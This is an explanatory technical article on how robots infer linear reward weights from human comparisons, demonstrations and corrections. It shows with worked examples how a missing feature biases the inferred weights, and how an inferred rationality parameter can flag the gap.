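# Detecting and repairing missing features in feature-based reward learning

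## How a robot infers a linear reward from human input

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from what the person does, then plans its behaviour accordingly. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each course of action available to the system, with higher numbers for those the person would prefer. Engineers can also write the rule by hand, but this is difficult, and Shi and Knox (2026) observe in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts commonly do it by trial and error. A long-established compromise is for engineers to list the things that might matter, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a fragile object, and for the system to learn only how much each one matters. This works if the list contains what the person cares about, but if it doesn't, the system still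 produces an estimate, which can be wrong.

### The cup and the laptop

Much of the research on this problem uses the same household task. A robot arm with seven joints carries a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a point just above a table, with a laptop in the way and a person close by. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had twelve people guide a real arm through the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a similar task, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker added as distractions.

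A *state* consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the objects at one moment. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from shelf to table. A *feature* is a function that turns a state into a number for one aspect of the task. In the scene that Merker and her co-authors built, the features that matter are the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is (how closely the hand's vertical axis lines up with the true vertical). A feature can also be a penalty, like the laptop feature in the 2020 experiments, which is zero outside a sphere around the laptop and grows as the hand moves further in.

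To score a whole trajectory, the robot adds up each feature over the states, multiplies each sum by a *weight*, and adds the results. This is a *linear reward*:

R(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ

Here Φ₁ is the sum of the first feature along the trajectory and w₁ is its weight. A positive weight means that the person wants more of the feature, a negative weight that the person wants less, and zero that the person does not care. (Several robotics papers write a cost to minimise instead, which is the same thing with the signs reversed.)

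This example uses two features, horizontal distance to the laptop and height above the table, both in decimetres, and two trajectories of three states each. The trajectories must have the same number of states because a longer one would accumulate more distance to the laptop just by having more states.

| | At the shelf | Midway | At the table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, distance to laptop | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
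| Direct path, height | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Detour, distance to laptop | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Detour, height | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

Suppose a person's weights are 0.8 on laptop distance and −0.6 on height. The direct path's reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 and the detour's is 0.8 × 12 − 0.6 × 11 = 3, so this person prefers the detour. Someone else cares only about keeping the cup low, with weights 0 and −1. For that person the rewards are −10 for the direct path and −11 for the detour, so they prefer the direct path. The robot can compute every sum in the table from the features, but it doesn't know the person's weights.

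### From a choice to a belief about weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead starts from behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is aimed at some reward, and infers that reward. The name usually refers to learning from demonstrations, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same reasoning covers many kinds of human input. Each piece of input is treated as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options.

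People do not always choose the best option, so the inference has to allow for error. The usual way is the *Boltzmann model*, which makes the probability of an option grow exponentially with its reward:

P(option | w, β) = exp(β × R(option)) ÷ [sum of exp(β × R) over all the options]

The multiplier β (beta) sets how closely the person's choices follow the reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the weights. After seeing a choice, its belief in a set of weights is proportional to its earlier belief times the probability that a person with those weights would have made that choice.

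Suppose the robot considers only the two people above, the one who cares about the laptop and the one who cares only about height, and initially treats them as equally likely. It then sees someone choose the detour.

| β | Chance that the laptop-minded person picks the detour | Chance that the height-minded person picks it | Belief in the laptop-minded weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
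| 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At β = 0 the model describes a person who picks at random, so the robot learns nothing from the choice. At β = 1 the choice is decent evidence, and a second detour would raise the robot's belief in the laptop-minded weights from 73% to 88%. At β = 10 one choice makes the robot nearly certain. As β grows without limit, the model describes a perfect optimiser, and the probabilities become a rule that the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative. In the example the detour adds 2 to the laptop sum and 1 to the height sum, so the rule is 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The laptop-minded weights satisfy it (1.6 − 0.6 = 1) and the height-minded ones do not (0 − 1 = −1).

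Jeon et al. derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin gives a lower β.

The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If the same paths are measured in centimetres, every difference in reward becomes ten times larger, so β = 1 has the effect that β = 10 had before. Similarly, doubling all the weights while halving β leaves the probability of each path unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict the weights to vectors of length one (both people above satisfy this), which makes values of β comparable across different weights. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but inferring it from the input is one way to notice that a feature is missing.

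### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

In a *pairwise comparison*, the case just worked through, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, so the sum in the formula's denominator has only two terms. Under a linear reward, each answer divides the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary.

In a *demonstration*, the person produces a trajectory, typically by guiding the robot's arm by hand from shelf to table while the motors only cancel its weight. The options are now all the trajectories the person could have shown. The denominator of the formula is therefore a sum over a vast set, which the robot approximates in practice, for example with a sample of plausible paths. The probability of a trajectory depends on which alternatives are in the set. Adding a third path with a reward of 1 for the person who cares about the laptop to the two in the table would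 lower the chance of the detour at β = 1 from 73% to 67%.

A *physical correction* is a push on the robot's arm while it moves. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push should count as information about how the robot should do the task. Robots had traditionally treated it as a disturbance and returned to their original motion once the person let go. Because a push lasts only a moment but the reward applies to a whole trajectory, the robot first converts the push into a trajectory. It smoothly bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the endpoints fixed, and uses the result as its estimate of what the person wanted. In the Boltzmann formula, the score of a push is the reward of the bent path minus a penalty for the person's effort, since people prefer not to push harder than they have to.

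With some approximations this yields a very simple update, which Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write for costs and which reads for rewards:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature sums of the bent path − feature sums of the planned path)

The constant α sets the size of the step. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot starts with the weights (0, −1), which penalize only height. It plans the direct path, and a person pushes it into the detour. The push changes the feature sums by (2, 1), so the weights become (0.2, −0.9). After a second identical push, the two paths tie. A third brings the weights to (0.6, −0.7), and the robot then prefers the detour without being pushed. The penalty on height has also weakened, though the person may not have intended the lift of the cup as a correction.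 Bobu and her co-authors found that people tend to change more than one feature by accident when they push.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much a robot learns from each kind of input in a small simulated world with a linear reward. With five inputs of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most, because each one is implicitly preferred to many alternatives, while a comparison or a correction adds a single constraint. With unlimited input, comparisons narrowed the range most, because any two trajectories can be compared. A robot can also combine all these kinds of input. The standard method, described in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), is to multiply the probabilities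 of all the inputs, assuming they are independent given the weights.

### Why the lists are short

The main reason to give a robot a short list of features is that it then needs less data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) considers a robot that has no such list and must learn the reward directly from the raw state. The robot watches one demonstration in which the cup stays away from the laptop. The person may care about the laptop, but she may also have just happened to hold the cup upright, or like curved paths. Ruling out such alternatives takes a lot of varied input, which is laborious for people to provide. A short list removes most of the alternatives before the person gives any input. With two features, the only unknown is the direction of the weight vector, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes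 no preference. With Shi and Knox's proposed method, the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features.

A short list of features is also practical during a task. Anyone can read a weight of 0.8 on laptop distance and object to it. Updating the weights after a push takes one addition per feature, and the arm can then replan while it is still carrying the cup.

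These methods are still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses a linear reward, and so does *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which selects features from language and learns their weights from demonstrations. Engineers used to write the list of features, but now a robot may learn some of them from data or get them from a language model given a description of the task.

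Mehta and Losey make a serious case against relying on a list of features. They ask why a robot arm that is new to a factory should already have a feature for the angle of chair legs when someone wants it to attach one. Their own system uses no list. It trains a neural network on the person's input, and they report that it learns new and unexpected tasks more accurately than the feature-based methods they tested it against. That is a real advantage, but Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that any model, with or without hand-written features, can fail to capture what moved a person to act.

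### What the inference takes for granted

The procedure assumes that some choice of weights on the listed features matches the person's reward. The set of all rewards the robot can represent, here every choice of weights, is its *hypothesis space*. Bayes' rule distributes all of the probability over this space and leaves none for the possibility that every reward in it is wrong. So even a robot that tracks its uncertainty is uncertain only about which weights are correct. *Misspecification* means that the person's true reward lies outside the hypothesis space.

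Suppose the arm keeps passing closer to the laptop than the person wants. The simplest explanation is that none of the robot's features measures distance to the laptop, so no choice of weights can express the person's preference.

A feature can also be on the robot's list but measured badly. Lourenço and colleagues describe a robot that learned a feature while a vase stood on top of a laptop. When the laptop later moves and the vase stays put, the robot has to determine which of the two the feature should follow. If it gets this wrong, its list includes the right concept, but the number it computes is not the one the person has in mind. As with a missing feature, the true reward is then usually outside the hypothesis space, even though the list looks complete. If the robot added a new feature every time this happened, the list would grow without limit, increasing the risk of learning from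 coincidences.

Finally, a feature can be present and correctly measured but *underspecified*, meaning that the input carries almost no evidence about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so their demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. The paper models this by giving each feature its own β, a measure of how consistently the person attended to it, so the exponent in the Boltzmann formula becomes the sum of βᵢwᵢΦᵢ. Because only the product βᵢwᵢ enters the calculation, a value near zero could mean that the person is indifferent to the laptop (wᵢ near zero) or that they care about it but were busy with the cup (βᵢ near zero). The robot cannot distinguish the two from the demonstrations alone. The person's true reward is inside the hypothesis space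 here, so the robot could represent it if someone supplied the missing evidence.

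## What a missing feature does to the inferred weights

Suppose a woman sits just behind the laptop and wants the arm to keep hot coffee away from her. She doesn't care about the laptop. The robot's feature list includes distance to the laptop but not distance to a person, so her reward lies outside its hypothesis space. After she answers a series of pairwise comparisons, the inference still returns a weight on distance to the laptop. With one small change to the choice model, a few lines of algebra give the exact weight.

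### Deriving the fitted weight

For each pair of trajectories A and B, let d₁ be how much more laptop distance A has than B, summed over the states, and let d₂ be how much more distance to the woman's body it has. She picks A whenever

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + noise > 0

where the noise is a fresh draw for every question from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call this a *probit* model. (With only two options, the Boltzmann model has the same form but a slightly different noise distribution, the logistic. Normal noise is easier to work with because two independent normal variables add up to another normal variable.) The chance that she picks A is G(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂), where G(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below x.

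The robot sees d₁ and her choice but not d₂. How the two differences relate depends on the room: where the laptop stands, where she sits and which paths the arm can take. Suppose the relation is

d₂ = r × d₁ + e

Here r is the extra distance from her body that comes, on average, with each extra unit of distance from the laptop. The remainder e is normal, independent of d₁, and has standard deviation t. Putting this into the rule for her choice gives

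(w₁ + r × w₂) × d₁ + (w₂ × e + noise) > 0

The robot cannot see anything in the second bracket, so all of it acts as noise, with variance 1 + w₂²t². But the robot's model assumes noise with a variance of 1. Dividing the whole expression by √(1 + w₂²t²) restores that without changing any choice, since dividing by a positive number can't move a sum across zero. Given enough comparisons, the robot therefore arrives at

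fitted weight on d₁ = (w₁ + r × w₂) ÷ √(1 + w₂²t²)

The numerator contains a *tilt*, meaning that the laptop feature picks up part of the weight that belongs to her body, in proportion to how closely the two distances move together. The denominator pulls the fitted weight towards zero. This *shrinkage* occurs because the part of the missing feature that the laptop feature can't capture makes her choices look more random.

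Econometricians know both effects from studies of why people take a job or buy a product, where the data always omit some of the reasons. *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016) gives the coefficient on an observed variable as the sum of that variable's own effect and, for each omitted variable, the omitted variable's effect times its dependence on the observed one. With one omitted variable, this sum is the numerator above. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, derives the denominator and credits the argument to Yatchew and Griliches (1985).

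### When the missing feature moves with a listed one

Let the woman's weights be w₁ = 0 on the laptop and w₂ = 2 on her body, with r = 0.8 and t = 0.6. The numerator is 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the denominator is √(1 + 4 × 0.36) = 1.56, so the robot infers a weight of about 1.02 on the laptop, even though she doesn't care about it.

This weight works fairly well as long as nothing in the room changes. If d₁ is standard normal across the pairs, d₂ also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with d₁ is 0.8. The robot always favours the path further from the laptop, while the woman, apart from noise in her answers, prefers the path further from her. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the robot and the woman agree in about 80% of comparisons. The robot predicts her actual answers, which include noise, about 75%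 of the time. A robot that could measure the distance to her body would only reach 85%. An engineer who saw the 75% would probably conclude that the robot had learned reasonably well from a slightly inconsistent person.

Now she changes seats, so steering away from the laptop moves the cup towards her and r becomes −0.8. Her preferences and the robot's weight of 1.02 haven't changed, but they now agree in only about 20% of comparisons. If the robot relearned the weight from scratch in the new arrangement, it would get −1.02 and conclude that she wants the cup close to the laptop.

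The woman's laptop weight is zero only if the other feature is body distance. The 2016 paper takes up a point that Pratt and Schlaifer made in 1988, that there is no unique way to say what the omitted variables are. Suppose we define a new feature as body distance minus 0.8 times laptop distance. The woman's 2d₂ then equals 1.6d₁ plus twice the difference in the new feature, so both descriptions imply the same preference for every pair of paths. On the new description she does care about the laptop, and in the original room the feature the robot lacks is unrelated to the one it has. It is therefore arbitrary to call the robot's error a mistake about the laptop, but its predictions fail when she changes seats whichever description one uses.

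In the example, the learned reward failed only when someone moved, but a learned reward can also fail when a system starts optimising it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. They included every feature needed to work out the true reward, and the learned rewards correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. The team then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

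| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward relied on the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which on those trajectories is almost as good as the distance. But a robot can increase this reward by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the signed difference keeps falling while the distance grows. Optimisation itself led the robot to states where the two measures were no longer correlated, without any change to the room. This behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward, against 124 for the successful robot's, so the search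 was not at fault.

These rewards relied on the wrong features even though the right ones were available, so the weights can be skewed even when no feature is missing. Tien and colleagues did find, however, that hiding relevant features from the learner could make the problem worse. Their results also count against giving the robot a much longer list of features as a remedy. In the reaching task, performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the input. A longer list may include the missing feature, but it also gives the learner more features to weight incorrectly.

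*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison pits a large red box against a small blue one, a reward based on colour makes no errors in training, but it later leads the robot to pick a small red box over a large blue one. They have the person add a short reason ("because it picks up the large box") and train the reward so that the stated reason, and as little else as possible, accounts for the preference. When they swapped the colours after training, this raised accuracy by up to 1.5 times over the methods they compared it with. It helps that the box's size is visible in the robot's images. A stated reason is harder to use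 when the robot cannot compute what it refers to.

Changing the scene is another way to separate two things that have always varied together. In an ambiguous scene in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), none of the models learned that the laptop itself mattered from corrections to the robot's motion alone. They all attached the feature to the area where the laptop and the cup had started. When the corrections moved the laptop away, one of the models learned roughly the right feature.

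### When the missing feature moves on its own

Shrinkage is easiest to see without any tilt. Suppose the robot now has two features, laptop distance and how upright the cup is, and another person gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. This person also gives a weight of 2 to distance from their body, which the robot still can't measure. Across the pairs, this distance varies independently of the listed features, with a standard deviation of 1. The numerators are therefore the true weights, and the denominator is √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so the robot infers weights of about 0.45 and 0.22.

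Both weights are less than half of what they should be, but the first is still twice the second, so the robot trades laptop distance against uprightness exactly as the person would. Cramer notes that, in choice models generally, leaving out a variable preserves the relative sizes of the coefficients and the ranking of cases. The predicted probabilities change, however. When one path has an advantage of 1 in laptop distance and the two are otherwise equal, body distance included, the person picks it 84% of the time, but the robot predicts 67%, which is a correct average over the body distances it can't see.

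This shrinkage does not occur in ordinary linear regression, where leaving out a variable unrelated to the others adds scatter but does not bias their coefficients. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, warns sociologists that because of the shrinkage they cannot simply compare logistic coefficients between groups, samples or points in time. Likewise, two robot users can care equally about a laptop and get different fitted weights for it because one of them has a strong concern that the features don't include.

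If all three features are standard normal, the robot agrees with this person's noiseless preference in about 66% of comparisons, although its trade-offs are right. The woman's robot, whose only weight was wrong, agreed with her 80% of the time when she was in her original seat. Anyone who judged the two robots by their predictions would choose the woman's, even though it goes on to move coffee towards her.

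### Why it looks like noise

If the weight vector is again scaled to length one, the weights 1 and 0.5 become the direction (0.89, 0.45) with β = 1.12. The omission lowers β to 0.5 but does not change the direction. However, β would be just as low for a person who cares only about the laptop and the cup's angle and whose choices are 2.24 times as noisy. A low β can therefore mean either that the feature list is incomplete or that the person is inconsistent, and the robot should respond differently in each case.

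In the probit model, the robot can't tell whether a feature is missing or the person has different weights on the features it knows, however many observations it has. Given d₁, the woman behind the laptop picks A with probability exactly G(1.02 × d₁). This curve is in the robot's model, even though her reward is outside its hypothesis space. Her answers therefore have the same distribution as if she cared only about the laptop, with a weight of 1.02. The robot can only run statistical tests on d₁ and her answers, so any test would flag a problem equally often in both cases. The robot can check its accuracy on new pairs from the same room, look for patterns in its errors or try a more flexible curve, but none of these will reveal the missing feature.

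Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the features it has and so mistake misspecification for slight noise. They expect that a lot more input would solve this, because eventually no single set of weights could explain all of it. In the comparison model, that is true only if the new input is of a different kind. The weight 1.02 would perfectly fit a million more comparisons from the same room, but no single weight can fit comparisons from both before and after she changes seats. They also call for research on how to query people for diverse input, and this example suggests that diversity matters more than amount.

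Asking the same question twice would also help. Take the person with three concerns and a pair of paths that score the same on both listed features. If the person is merely noisy, the second answer matches the first half the time. If they care about body distance, the difference in body distance is the same on both occasions, and the answers match about 80% of the time. (This assumes that the noise is fresh each time. People may also just remember what they answered before.)

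The logistic noise of the Boltzmann model has a variance of about 3.29 rather than 1, which changes these results slightly. The denominator becomes √(1 + w₂²t²/3.29), and the weights 1 and 0.5 shrink to about 0.67 and 0.34. These figures are approximate because the sum of a logistic variable and a normal one is not logistic. To see how much this matters, Cramer simulated choices that depended equally on two unrelated variables and then dropped one of them. The formula predicted that the remaining coefficient would fall to 0.70 of its value, and on average it fell to 0.66. The gap was largest when the dropped variable took only two values, where the coefficient fell to 0.61. In every case, the average effect of the remaining variable on the probability of a choice changed by no more than half a percent.

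The logistic fit is not exact, so a test on a large enough sample could detect a slight error in the curve's shape. This would show only that the noise isn't logistic, which may well be true even when the feature list includes everything people care about.

### Why more data makes the robot surer

In the woman's original seat, the fitted weight on the laptop is 1.02, while the correct weight is 0. With a weight of 0, the robot's model gives each of her answers a probability of one half. With a weight of 1.02, the log probability of the answers she chooses is higher by about 0.20 on average. By Bayes' rule, each answer therefore typically multiplies the odds in favour of 1.02 by e^0.20, or about 1.2. After 50 answers, the odds are roughly 20,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong weight.

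The 0.20 is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the average of log(true probability ÷ model's probability) over the data that the world really produces. It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Here it is zero for the weight 1.02 and 0.20 for the weight 0. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when no parameter is right and certain conditions hold, beliefs end up confined to a set of parameters that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. If the set contains several points, the beliefs need not converge within it.

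Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, under regularity conditions, when a single parameter is closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, beliefs concentrate around it and become approximately normal. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved versions without the usual smoothness conditions for models with concave log-likelihoods, including probit and logistic comparisons with a linear reward. If the woman's robot starts from a vague prior, the central 95% of its belief about the laptop weight runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 after 100 answers and from 0.99 to 1.06 after 10,000. The correct value of 0 is far outside both ranges.

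The width of such a range can also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normal data with a variance of 1 when the real variance is different. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% range for the mean contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. The range for the laptop weight has the right width, since the robot's model fits the woman's answers exactly, but it describes uncertainty about 1.02, which isn't her real laptop weight.

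These theorems concern data from a source that the learner doesn't influence. A robot often does influence its data, because its current beliefs decide which path it takes and so what people get to react to. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied a learner of this sort. It chooses repeatedly between two actions and has two models of how well each action pays, neither of which has to be right. In every round it draws one of the models at random according to its current beliefs, takes the action that this model recommends, and updates on the payoff. (This rule is *Thompson sampling*.)

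When the two models imply different actions, the learner's beliefs depend on which model better fits the data each action produces. If one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, beliefs converge on that model. If each model fits better than the other on data from its own action, the learner eventually settles permanently on one. Early chance events determine which one, and it may be the one that leads to the worse action. If each model fits worse than the other on data from its own action, beliefs keep swinging between the two, because the more the learner trusts a model, the more evidence it collects against it.

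Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that chooses between a high and a low price and misjudges how strongly buyers react to price. If it underestimates the reaction, the high price can sell less than either model predicts, which favours the model that recommends the low price. The low price then sells more than either predicts, which favours the other model, so the firm can keep switching between prices. If it overestimates the reaction, it settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. Losses from endless switching or from settling on the worse price grow in proportion to time, so more experience doesn't reduce the average loss.

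Their learner observes payoffs rather than a person's choices, so the results don't transfer directly to the robot arm, but a wrong belief could sustain itself in a similar way. A robot that is nearly certain the woman cares about the laptop will mostly carry the cup far from it. It will then seldom take a path that passes close to the laptop and far from her, so it will seldom see the reaction that would contradict its belief.

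## Detecting a missing feature from demonstrations

With a fixed β, a robot can respond to a surprising demonstration only by changing its weights. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β as well, and they call the inferred value *situational confidence*. If some choice of weights explains the demonstration, a high β fits best with those weights. If no choice does, the demonstration looks almost random under all of them, and the inferred β is low for every choice. They take this as a sign that the person cares about something the robot can't represent.

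### Inferring β and the weights together

The robot holds a belief in every pair of a weighting w and a value of β, and it updates all these beliefs after each demonstration:

new belief in (w, β) = P(demonstration | w, β) × old belief in (w, β) ÷ [sum of these products over all pairs]

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability, with the demonstration as the chosen option. Suppose, for example, that the cup has only four possible paths, with these feature sums in arbitrary units.

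| Path | Distance from the laptop | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Wide of the laptop | 3 | 0 |
| Low over the table | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 |
| Clear of the person's body | 1 | 1 |

The robot considers three weightings: laptop only (1, 0), table only (0, 1) and an equal mix (0.71, 0.71). It pairs each with β values of 0.1, 1 and 10, and initially assigns equal probability to all nine pairs. One demonstration changes those probabilities as follows.

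| Demonstration and weighting | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path, laptop only | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Wide path, table only | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Wide path, equal mix | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Path clear of the body, laptop only | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| Path clear of the body, table only | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| Path clear of the body, equal mix | 24% | 11% | 0% |

After the wide path, the robot is 73% sure that the person cares only about the laptop, with the largest share of that probability at the highest β. The path clear of the body is most likely at the lowest β under every weighting, and after seeing it, the robot still gives each weighting about the one-third probability it started with. If β were fixed at 10, the robot would instead become 99% certain of the equal mix after this second demonstration. The path is the worst of the four under that weighting, but the other two weightings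 make it even less likely.

For a given weighting of the features, the most likely β is the one at which the model's predicted paths have the same average reward as the demonstration. At β = 0 the model gives every path the same probability, so a demonstration with no more reward than the average path gets the lowest β available. A demonstration that follows the best path gets the highest β available.

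The weights need a fixed length of one. Otherwise, when its features explain a demonstration poorly, the robot could make all its weights tiny and keep β high.

Bobu and colleagues approximated the sum over all the paths a real arm could take by drawing random weightings, having an optimiser find a good path for each, and using the resulting 1,500 paths as the alternatives. They concede that they can't justify this sampling theoretically, though it worked in practice. They also replaced the continuous range of weights with a grid. Each of three weights could be 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling, which leaves 19 distinct weightings, and β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100. The robot compared the 171 pairs of weighting and β, none of which had a negative weight.

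Under their rule, the robot flags a demonstration if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for *every* weighting. With ε at 0.5, the robot in the example would flag the path clear of the body but not the wide path, because a single weighting with a high β is enough to prevent a flag. The size of β depends on the task, so they suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to help choose ε.

### What to do about a low β

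The idea came from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which addressed how to fly a small quadcopter safely past someone walking through a room. The quadcopter's model assumes that people walk straight to a destination included in the model, so a person who steps around an undetected coffee spill looks irrational. Fisac and his colleagues treated β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, whereas researchers had traditionally treated it as a measure of the person's rationality. As β falls, the predictions spread over more of the room and the quadcopter leaves more space.

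They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which either inferred β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. With the spill on the floor, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance when it inferred β, but came closer to the person with either fixed value. Inferring β also got it to its goal sooner. When people headed for a destination the quadcopter didn't know about, it kept similar distances under all three settings, but inferring β saved several seconds.

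The quadcopter doesn't need to know why its prediction failed, because it should leave more room whether the person is avoiding a spill or pacing on the phone. A robot arm learning its own task has a harder decision, and Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses. If the robot and the person are working together, for example carrying something between them, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. If the robot is doing a job it already knows while a person occasionally intervenes, it can discard the input it can't explain and carry on.

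The robot can also work without a threshold by summing its belief in each weighting over all values of β and picking the path with the highest expected reward. In the example, the demonstration that stays clear of the body leaves the belief about the weights almost unchanged, so the robot hardly changes its behaviour. If all the belief were on β = 0, the demonstration would have no effect. The real-time method for corrections, described in the next section, approximates this. A variant multiplies each reward by its β, which gives priority to the parts of the task the robot is most confident about.

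Discarding input makes sense if someone bumped into the robot's arm. But if a person was showing the robot how to keep hot coffee away from her, a robot that discards her input will go on carrying coffee past her. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) presents a more useful response for robots that a person steers while the robot infers their intent and helps. When none of the intents the robot knows can explain the steering, it returns control to the person, observes them finish the task without interference, and adds the new intent to those it knows. In a user study, this method outperformed earlier ones on tasks the robot didn't know and still performed well on tasks it already knew.

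### Twelve people and a JACO arm

Bobu and colleagues tested their inference on demonstrations that twelve people gave with the cup and a JACO arm. In all four scenarios, the robot had features for efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. The scenarios differed only in the instruction to the participants or where they started. They ran the inference afterwards, first on single demonstrations and then on all twelve together.

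In the first scenario, the participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot could measure the distance between the two. Ten of the twelve demonstrations produced a high β on the correct weighting. For one particularly good demonstration, β peaked at 100, the top of the grid, but for all twelve together it peaked at about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot was still more certain of the weighting after twelve demonstrations than after one.

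The same thing happens in the four-path example. With ten demonstrations of the wide path, the best-fitting β for the laptop-only weighting is the highest value on the grid. Adding two demonstrations of the path clear of the body lowers it to about 1.3. A few careless demonstrations can therefore lower β a lot even when the feature list is complete, so a threshold calibrated on perfect simulated paths could raise false alarms with real people.

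In the second scenario, the participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. As intended, β was low under every weighting. Pooling all twelve demonstrations moved even more of the belief to the lowest values of β.

Another scenario produced a poor fit even though no feature was missing. The participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's feature for this added up the distance to the table at every point of the path. The best path under this feature lowers the cup to just above the table immediately and then moves it along at that height. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them. After a single demonstration, the robot's belief had no clear peak, although it gave more probability to weightings that favoured the table. With all twelve demonstrations, it settled on the right weighting with a reasonably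 high β.

### When the wrong feature fits

The remaining scenario tests whether a missing feature produces a low β. Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred a high β for the laptop-only weighting, so it was confident about a feature the person had not been thinking of. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest route around their bodies, and one of these demonstrations produced a low β for every weighting. Pooling all twelve demonstrations, the robot somewhat favored the laptop weighting, but with a lower β than when participants were trying to avoid the laptop.

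Bobu and colleagues call this a clear limitation, but they also consider the robot's conclusions reasonable, because either it performs the task well using another feature or it has low confidence that it has understood. As the derivation in the previous section showed, the robot no longer performs well once the woman changes seats, and its high β gives it no warning. In a short summary of the work, *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu (2020) writes that poorly explained input always led to low β, however many demonstrations there were. That fits the second scenario, but in this one β is high. A low β under every weighting is evidence that something in the robot's model is wrong, but the feature list may still be incomplete when β is high.

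Giving the robot more hypotheses can make detection harder. Bobu and colleagues concede that in a sufficiently expressive space there may always be some hypothesis that explains the input. In the four-path example, suppose the robot also considers the weighting (−0.71, −0.71), which describes someone who wants the cup near the laptop and high above the table. Under this weighting, the path clear of the body is the best of the four. One demonstration of that path raises the robot's belief in the new weighting from 25% to 63%, mostly at β = 10, and the robot no longer detects that it lacks a feature for the woman's body. Instead, it confidently attributes her demonstration to an absurd preference. On the real arm, the ban on negative weights ruled out such explanations.

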